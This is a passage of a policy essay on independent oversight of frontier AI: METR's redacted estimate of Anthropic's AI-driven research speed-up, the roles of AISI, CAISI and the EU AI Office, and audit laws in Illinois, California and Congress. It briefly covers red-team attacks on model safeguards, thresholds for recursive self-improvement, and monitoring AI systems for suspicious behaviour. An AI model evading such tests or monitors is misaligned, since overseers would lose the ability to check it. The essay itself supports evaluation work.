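METR is much less certain of its next finding, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. Its best guess is about 80%. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR doubts they explain why it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and does little research on its own so far. One employee described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

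The timing also fits, because progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. I think this is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Better evidence for the 80% may exist, but Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on the subject.

### Twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the average from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed. In May, it had been similarly doubtful about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees.

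Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a much smaller acceleration overall. Suppose half the time needed to build a model goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. The total time falls to

0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54

of what it was, so the company works about 1.8 times as fast. If AI made the first half instantaneous, the company would still only double its speed. The real split is unknown, but the example shows why a huge gain for individuals tells us little about whether a company has crossed a line at two.

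Another estimate uses the amount of code produced rather than people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. Even if his estimate is right, progress may not have sped up as much as output per researcher, because the remaining discoveries may be harder to make.

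### Was the Opus 5.5 claim right?

Anthropic said in the September system card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also said in the card that development had sped up by a factor of 1.5 or more.

METR's central figures are consistent with the claim if it refers to the effect of AI alone. At 1.9 times the old pace, the gain is 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of that gain, it has added 0.72, for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one. METR also thinks AI's share was smaller at the start of the period, which makes a *sustained* doubling from AI even less likely.

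But METR's results do not support much confidence in the claim. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace, an overall acceleration of 2.25 would mean that AI alone had doubled the pace, and 2.25 is well inside METR's interval. METR also found its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having caused a doubling. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Model 4 finished training in September or October and Anthropic may not have had the model's scores when it wrote the card.

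The bigger problem is that the claim in the card differs from the threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, but the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

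Suppose progress had exactly doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the gain. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, so Anthropic could truthfully deny an AI-attributable doubling and still have met its threshold. A reader could therefore be wrong to take the sentence in the card as an assurance that the company was below the threshold, even if every figure behind it was right.

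METR's five-task test for the card could not have revealed this. With Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the pace itself and put it at about the level the threshold describes.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about acceleration in its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

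A figure of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was literally true. It also hid how close Anthropic thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' study of October and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by then. These views are compatible because they concern dates three months apart.

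Anthropic's own position changed within weeks. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces the changes through three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
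- On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The second version weakens the September claim further. If Anthropic had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened, then not seeing a doubling in its internal measures was limited evidence that none was under way. Benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them, which is a good reason for the policy to count expectations as well.

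In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the third version, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because this one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

The determination matters because Anthropic's policy says that, once the threshold is met, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research. In the November prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

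McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. That month, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. Such limits would require someone to measure the speed, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests that measuring it precisely would be hard.

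### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included forecasts for future models and, according to thezvi, analysis of possible bottlenecks. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the cuts also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of acceleration.

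METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were better than those of the summer pilot at OpenAI, where evaluators could not reveal redactions at all. But METR accepts that the public still has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

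McCandlish defended the cuts but conceded that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

Brinsa objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence for it. thezvi would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. He supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to see the full report.

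McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods, because if METR found that a particular technique had made research much faster, publishing it could help every rival. The argument is much weaker for a statement of how fast Anthropic is moving or how unsure it is of its pace. Telling the public in August that the acceleration might already exceed a factor of two would have given competitors little they could use. The danger of a public roadmap also doesn't explain why a government body or a second evaluator should not read the full report in confidence.

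### Relying on METR's judgement

The redactions make it harder for outsiders to debate METR's conclusion. Ord criticised the benchmark scores. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord cannot check this or respond to it without seeing that evidence.

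Readers can partly check METR's conclusion using public data. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced by it. But public data cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI, so on that question readers mostly have to decide whether they trust METR.

There are reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and its conclusion was less comfortable for the company than Anthropic's public position. METR also seems to have changed its mind, since thezvi reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. But a finding of rapid progress may not be bad news for a company about to sell shares, so its publication doesn't prove that METR could have published whatever it found.

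An honest evaluator can also make mistakes, and readers of the November report cannot check METR's work the way METR checked Anthropic's. In May, METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer only because it could see the details behind the company's summary. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have reached a different figure from the same data.

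Access changed what METR could learn. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said after the report that he had been seriously wrong. METR's understanding of the likely bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. If the study had stopped after two weeks, METR might have published a view it later abandoned. It ultimately found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

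## Governments as evaluators: the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union

METR could measure Anthropic's pace only because Anthropic agreed to open its records. A government could require such access by law, but so far the United Kingdom and the United States have relied on developers' consent, and only the European Union has given its evaluators a legal right to examine frontier models.

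The British evaluator is AISI. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's evaluator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
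|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | 50 in McAleese's 2025 count, mostly outside technical research |
| Why developers cooperate | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal duty, backed by fines |
| What evaluators can examine | Unreleased models | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards, including in classified settings | Models on the EU market, including source code |
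| Publication | Research and combined results for many models | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 | Must protect trade secrets |

### How Britain tests models before release

Developers give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) their models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI measures what a model can do in areas such as hacking, and tests its safeguards by attacking them. AISI's September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, mentions automated tools that search for ways past a model's defences. The team shares its findings with developers, British officials and other governments. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model.

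In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. AISI doesn't seem to want to become a regulator either, since it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

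Being part of a government has not always given AISI more time to test models. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, and so did Apollo, which has far fewer staff. AISI also cannot block a release. In an exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Even if AISI had foreseen the problem, it could only have warned the company.

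### Hiring specialists on a civil service salary

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. McAleese counted 50 people there in 2025. Growth probably explains some of the difference, and the institute's figure may also include people he would not have counted as safety researchers. By either count, the institute has more technical staff than METR.

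Civil service hiring rules made it hard to build such a team. British departments normally have to fill jobs through fair and open competition, but the researchers AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the regulator let AISI make a small number of appointments outside those rules as a pilot, then allowed more once the pilot had worked. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. Such exceptions are meant to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so AISI may lose some people just as they become experienced.

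AISI also pays more than the normal civil service scale. Most offers in its September advertisement fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top grade, the base salary is £74,605 and a technical allowance nearly doubles it. Developers still pay far more, and the $10 million packages that Fortune reported are dozens of times larger. But AISI can offer recruits early access to several companies' models, which would be hard to get elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

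### Comparing models from rival developers

In a 2026 evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

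A developer may show in a system card that its filters stop criminals from using its new closed model to hack. If AISI is right, those filters may hold off the danger for only a few months, because criminals can then run an open model of similar ability without any filters. A developer testing its own model has little reason to work out how long that protection will last.

A private evaluator could have made the same comparison, which needed only released models. AISI's advantages here are money and a long series of earlier tests. In July 2026 it warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because results depend on how much computing power the testers use. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI has priority access to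 a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can afford tests that a small nonprofit might have to skip.

AISI publishes less about individual models before release. Its first trends report, in December 2025, combined results from more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). These results show how fast abilities are improving, but readers can't use them to check a particular claim in a system card. To do that, they often depend on the developer's account of what AISI found.

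### Seventeen days without early access

AISI's position became much weaker in September 2026. It disclosed in a letter that Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

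AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that countries relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

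AISI, the best-staffed evaluator in the field, had the same staff and skills throughout those 17 days but could not get the models. Access was scarcer for it than staff or skills. The interruption was short, though, and the practical damage depends on which models AISI would otherwise have tested.

Members of Parliament had already begun to question the voluntary approach. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Britain could require companies by law to share models before selling them there, but such a law would be hard to enforce if the US government told an American company not to comply.

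### What CAISI can do with secret knowledge

CAISI also tests models under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the other companies it works with. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

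By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Classified knowledge gives CAISI an advantage that private evaluators can't acquire on their own. If a model suggests a way to make a nerve agent more stable, a university chemist can compare the suggestion with published research, but may not know whether it resembles a method that a government has tried and kept secret. An official with the right clearance can find out, and can also check whether a hacking technique suggested by a model is one that intelligence agencies know a hostile state is using.

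But CAISI can't publish the secret it used to judge the answer, so outsiders would have to take its conclusion on trust, even more than they do with METR's conclusions from redacted evidence.

### A small office under political control

CAISI has much less money than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of which is this year's share of a two-year loan. AISI has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) counts only CAISI's regular $10 million and puts the British budget at about eight times as much.

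The people CAISI does have are well regarded. When Transformer published its article in mid-2026, CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. But the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This could mean that CAISI found fewer or reported them only in private.

CAISI gets some of its expertise from companies. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISI. The government chose the subject, chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the data private so that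 developers can't train their models on it.

Political interference has been a bigger problem for CAISI than a lack of skill. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and in November CAISI still had only an acting head. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, Congress began asking why.

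CAISI has also had little influence on the decisions its tests might inform. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable after a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the outcome. No law requires anyone in the government or at a developer to consider its findings.

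In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November, the Associated Press wrote that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

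Both outcomes are possible, but people outside the government can't tell which is happening while CAISI's reports are secret. American car-safety officials, by contrast, crash-test vehicles and publish the data. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to sideline, but it would still be much smaller than AISI.

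### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act solves part of the problem AISI faces. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, mainly through the AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information needed to check whether the developer is following the law. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert.

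The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to explain the request and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is therefore in a much stronger position than AISI, because a developer can't simply withdraw its cooperation.

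The Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office may struggle to examine the unreleased models that METR considers most in need of checking. The phrase "appropriate technical means" also leaves unclear whether evaluators can see a model's activations or fine-tune it.

The AI Office also needs people who can use the access. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it, including members of the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. The Office already has a contract with METR. Hiring outsiders means it doesn't need to build a team as large as AISI's, but it has to draw on the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

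### Too few evaluators for the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice relies more directly on outside experts, because developers that sign it agree to involve independent evaluators in testing their most capable models. They also promise these evaluators "appropriate" access. If that only means the access developers usually give, companies could make five days of testing the standard by all allowing five days.

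Even a generous standard would be hard to meet with the evaluators available. The code names four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose ten companies, the middle of the range the code's drafters expected, each release four models a year, and testing each model for each risk takes four people four weeks:

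10 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 2,560 weeks of work

At 46 working weeks a year, that would take about 56 people working full-time. METR and Apollo together had about 50 technical staff in McAleese's count, and few of them are experts on weapons or manipulation. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, since many releases are minor updates and some tests take longer than four weeks.

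A shortage like this makes a legal duty harder to enforce. Regulators can hardly punish a developer for failing to hire experts when none are available. But if they excuse any developer that finds nobody suitable, a company could search late, or offer terms that good evaluators would refuse, and then release its model without an outside test.

### Whether governments should do the testing themselves

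Public evaluators have no client to please, and a law can free them from depending on developers' goodwill. They can compare rival companies' models and use secret information. But they answer to politicians, who may want a reassuring result or no result. The British government hopes to attract AI companies as well as test their models, and the Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of foreign ones.

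Public officials also have ties to the industry. In her September letter, Onwurah said it was a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. ARIA does not test models for the government, but the case shows that people move between the state and the developers, as they do between the developers and METR.

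Private evaluators can usually hire faster, pay more and publish without a minister's approval. The $71 million committed to METR in six months was nearly five times CAISI's funding for 2026, though METR may spend it over several years. METR also published critical reviews of Anthropic's work while CAISI could not publish any of its assessments. However, private evaluators can lose the donors or customers who fund them.

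Public accountability does not guarantee openness either. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet AISI. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away.

Governments and private evaluators already share some of the work. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The EU could go further by using its legal powers to send private experts into a developer. Evaluators such as METR or Apollo would not need the company's permission for this, but they would still need its goodwill for their other projects.

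## Laws that require or license private auditors

American lawmakers have so far relied on private auditors instead of giving government evaluators powers like the EU's. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that makes large developers hire an auditor every year. California passed two laws about recognising and registering auditors, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would require audits and license some of the organisations that do the checking.

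### Illinois requires an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on safety reporting, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

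The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers only those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test exempts a well-funded start-up that trains a model this large before it has many customers, even though the model could be dangerous before anyone sells it.

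Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which require each large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides which abilities are too dangerous, how it protects its models' weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. But the act lets developers set their own danger thresholds, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass its audit every year.

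The same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers also may not mislead people about how well they follow their frameworks. Read literally, these rules require auditors to check safety claims. For example, an auditor could compare Anthropic's public and private statements of August 2026 about its acceleration and ask whether the public one was misleading. The company could reply that it was accurate, and the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

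Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer can make them read these on its premises and restrict their notes. The act doesn't mention access to staff, systems or models, so a developer might argue that it need not allow interviews or tests. The act protects safety employees who report dangers to government officials or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to auditors. Employees who remember the dismissals at OpenAI may be careful about what they tell an auditor.

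The auditors must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. They must also describe their methods and evidence, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can.

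The Illinois act gives state officials a right to the redacted report only, so the developer and its auditor may be the only ones who read the full version. METR can say publicly when it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, but the act gives auditors no such right and lets the developer bind them to confidentiality.

Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to get its first audit. The risk of bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive.

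### California recognises auditors but doesn't require them

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that a state agency has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

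An applicant will have to submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance for misrepresentations or cybersecurity lapses.

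The agency will get advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know a lot about testing models, but their involvement means that AI companies will help decide who is fit to check them.

*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the state must certify organisations by January 2028, but the enacted law only requires criteria and procedures by then. The criteria refer to models "in operation", so it's unclear whether recognition will allow an organisation to assess a model still in training.

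The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers also gain little by using an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Under the original bill, as described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a recognised body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers strong reasons both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption, which reduced that danger but also removed the main incentive to take part. Customers or insurers might still ask for an IVO's opinion.

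The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under any state statute. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the bill as of March 2026, adds that auditors would have to enrol, follow industry standards, avoid conflicts of interest and keep information confidential, and that the state would handle reports of misconduct.

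Based on these descriptions, the register checks auditors' conduct more than their skill. It may also cover few frontier audits at first, because California, unlike Illinois, doesn't require frontier developers to be audited.

### The FRONTIER Act would license the checkers

Fathom, a nonprofit headed by Andrew Freedman, contributed much to the idea of licensed verification organisations. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's "source", California's term for a group that brings a proposal to a legislator. Fathom hopes licensed organisations will compete with one another. When the federal bill appeared, Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent checks on frontier AI.

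Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026).

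The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit, in almost the same words as the Illinois act, but would also give the auditors a right of access to staff and systems. The bill would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, so it would include some start-ups that the Illinois act leaves out.

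Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework and other precautions were good enough, while the compliance auditor checks whether the company followed the framework. The IVO would examine models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

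The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. I doubt anyone can do this with much precision. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving had a wide range, even though that is a much simpler question.

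The process itself is more concrete:

- The IVO reports at least every six months and sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
- The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
- The developer publishes a redacted version. Officials can see the full report and challenge cuts that they think go too far.
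- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to suspend work on the model or stop using it.

Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, which would cost a developer far more over a year than the Illinois penalties.

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work because it couldn't pay for a disaster, but fear of being sued also helps keep auditors careful. An IVO could instead lose its licence if it approved a developer whose precautions turned out to be inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

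The FRONTIER Act could also end the Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own frontier auditing duties, and lists SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the first Illinois audits might never happen, and developers would have until mid-2028 to hire auditors under the federal law.

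The bill's single national rule would suit developers that don't want to satisfy several states at once, but they may not support the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry pushback against an earlier draft, including criticism of its "aggressive auditing regime".

### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September commits them to much less. It is a one-page voluntary document in which they promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It sets no method, minimum access or duration, so a company could claim to have kept the promise after either a week of black-box testing or a year-long audit.

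An Illinois auditor would mainly have to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. OpenAI's November agreements, which the company has linked to the accord, do not cover this.

### When companies choose and pay their auditors

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all let developers choose their own auditors. This gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient, even if the current fee doesn't depend on the result.

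The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment on this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the state regulator, they randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules.

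Plants in the new system were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing their own, as they had before. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another, so this was a modest but real improvement.)

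The table shows how far each law shares the features of the Gujarat reform.

| Feature in Gujarat | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer chooses whether to hire an IVO and which one | No, the developer chooses, but very large developers need a licensed IVO |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No, the developer can pay, but not according to the result | No, the developer can pay market rates, but not according to the result | No central pool; the Illinois payment rule applies to compliance audits, and regulations would cover IVOs' funding and conflicts |
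| Back-checks | None required | None required | Officials can order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | None, but the agency can withdraw recognition | None, but an IVO can lose its licence over inadequate precautions it failed to identify |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest, mainly because officials could have someone repeat an IVO's work. But officials would choose when to do this, whereas in Gujarat a random sample of readings was retaken, and auditors knew that anyone's could be included. The White House accord has none of the four features.

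The comparison between factories and AI companies is limited, because a second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers, but nobody can do this for a judgement that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals. Still, much of an AI audit consists of facts that someone could re-check, such as whether the company ran a test before release or how many employees gave a particular answer in a survey. METR found Anthropic's miscounted survey response in this way. Regulators could pick a few such facts at random from every report and have someone else verify them.

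Random assignment by a regulator would be harder because it needs a pool of auditors who can do one another's jobs. Only a few organisations are qualified, and most of them specialise in one kind of risk.

Paying auditors from a central pool looks like the easiest feature of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its act, so legislators could collect auditors' fees in the same way. A pool would not remove all the pressure on auditors to please developers, because developers would still choose their auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how well central payment would work alone.

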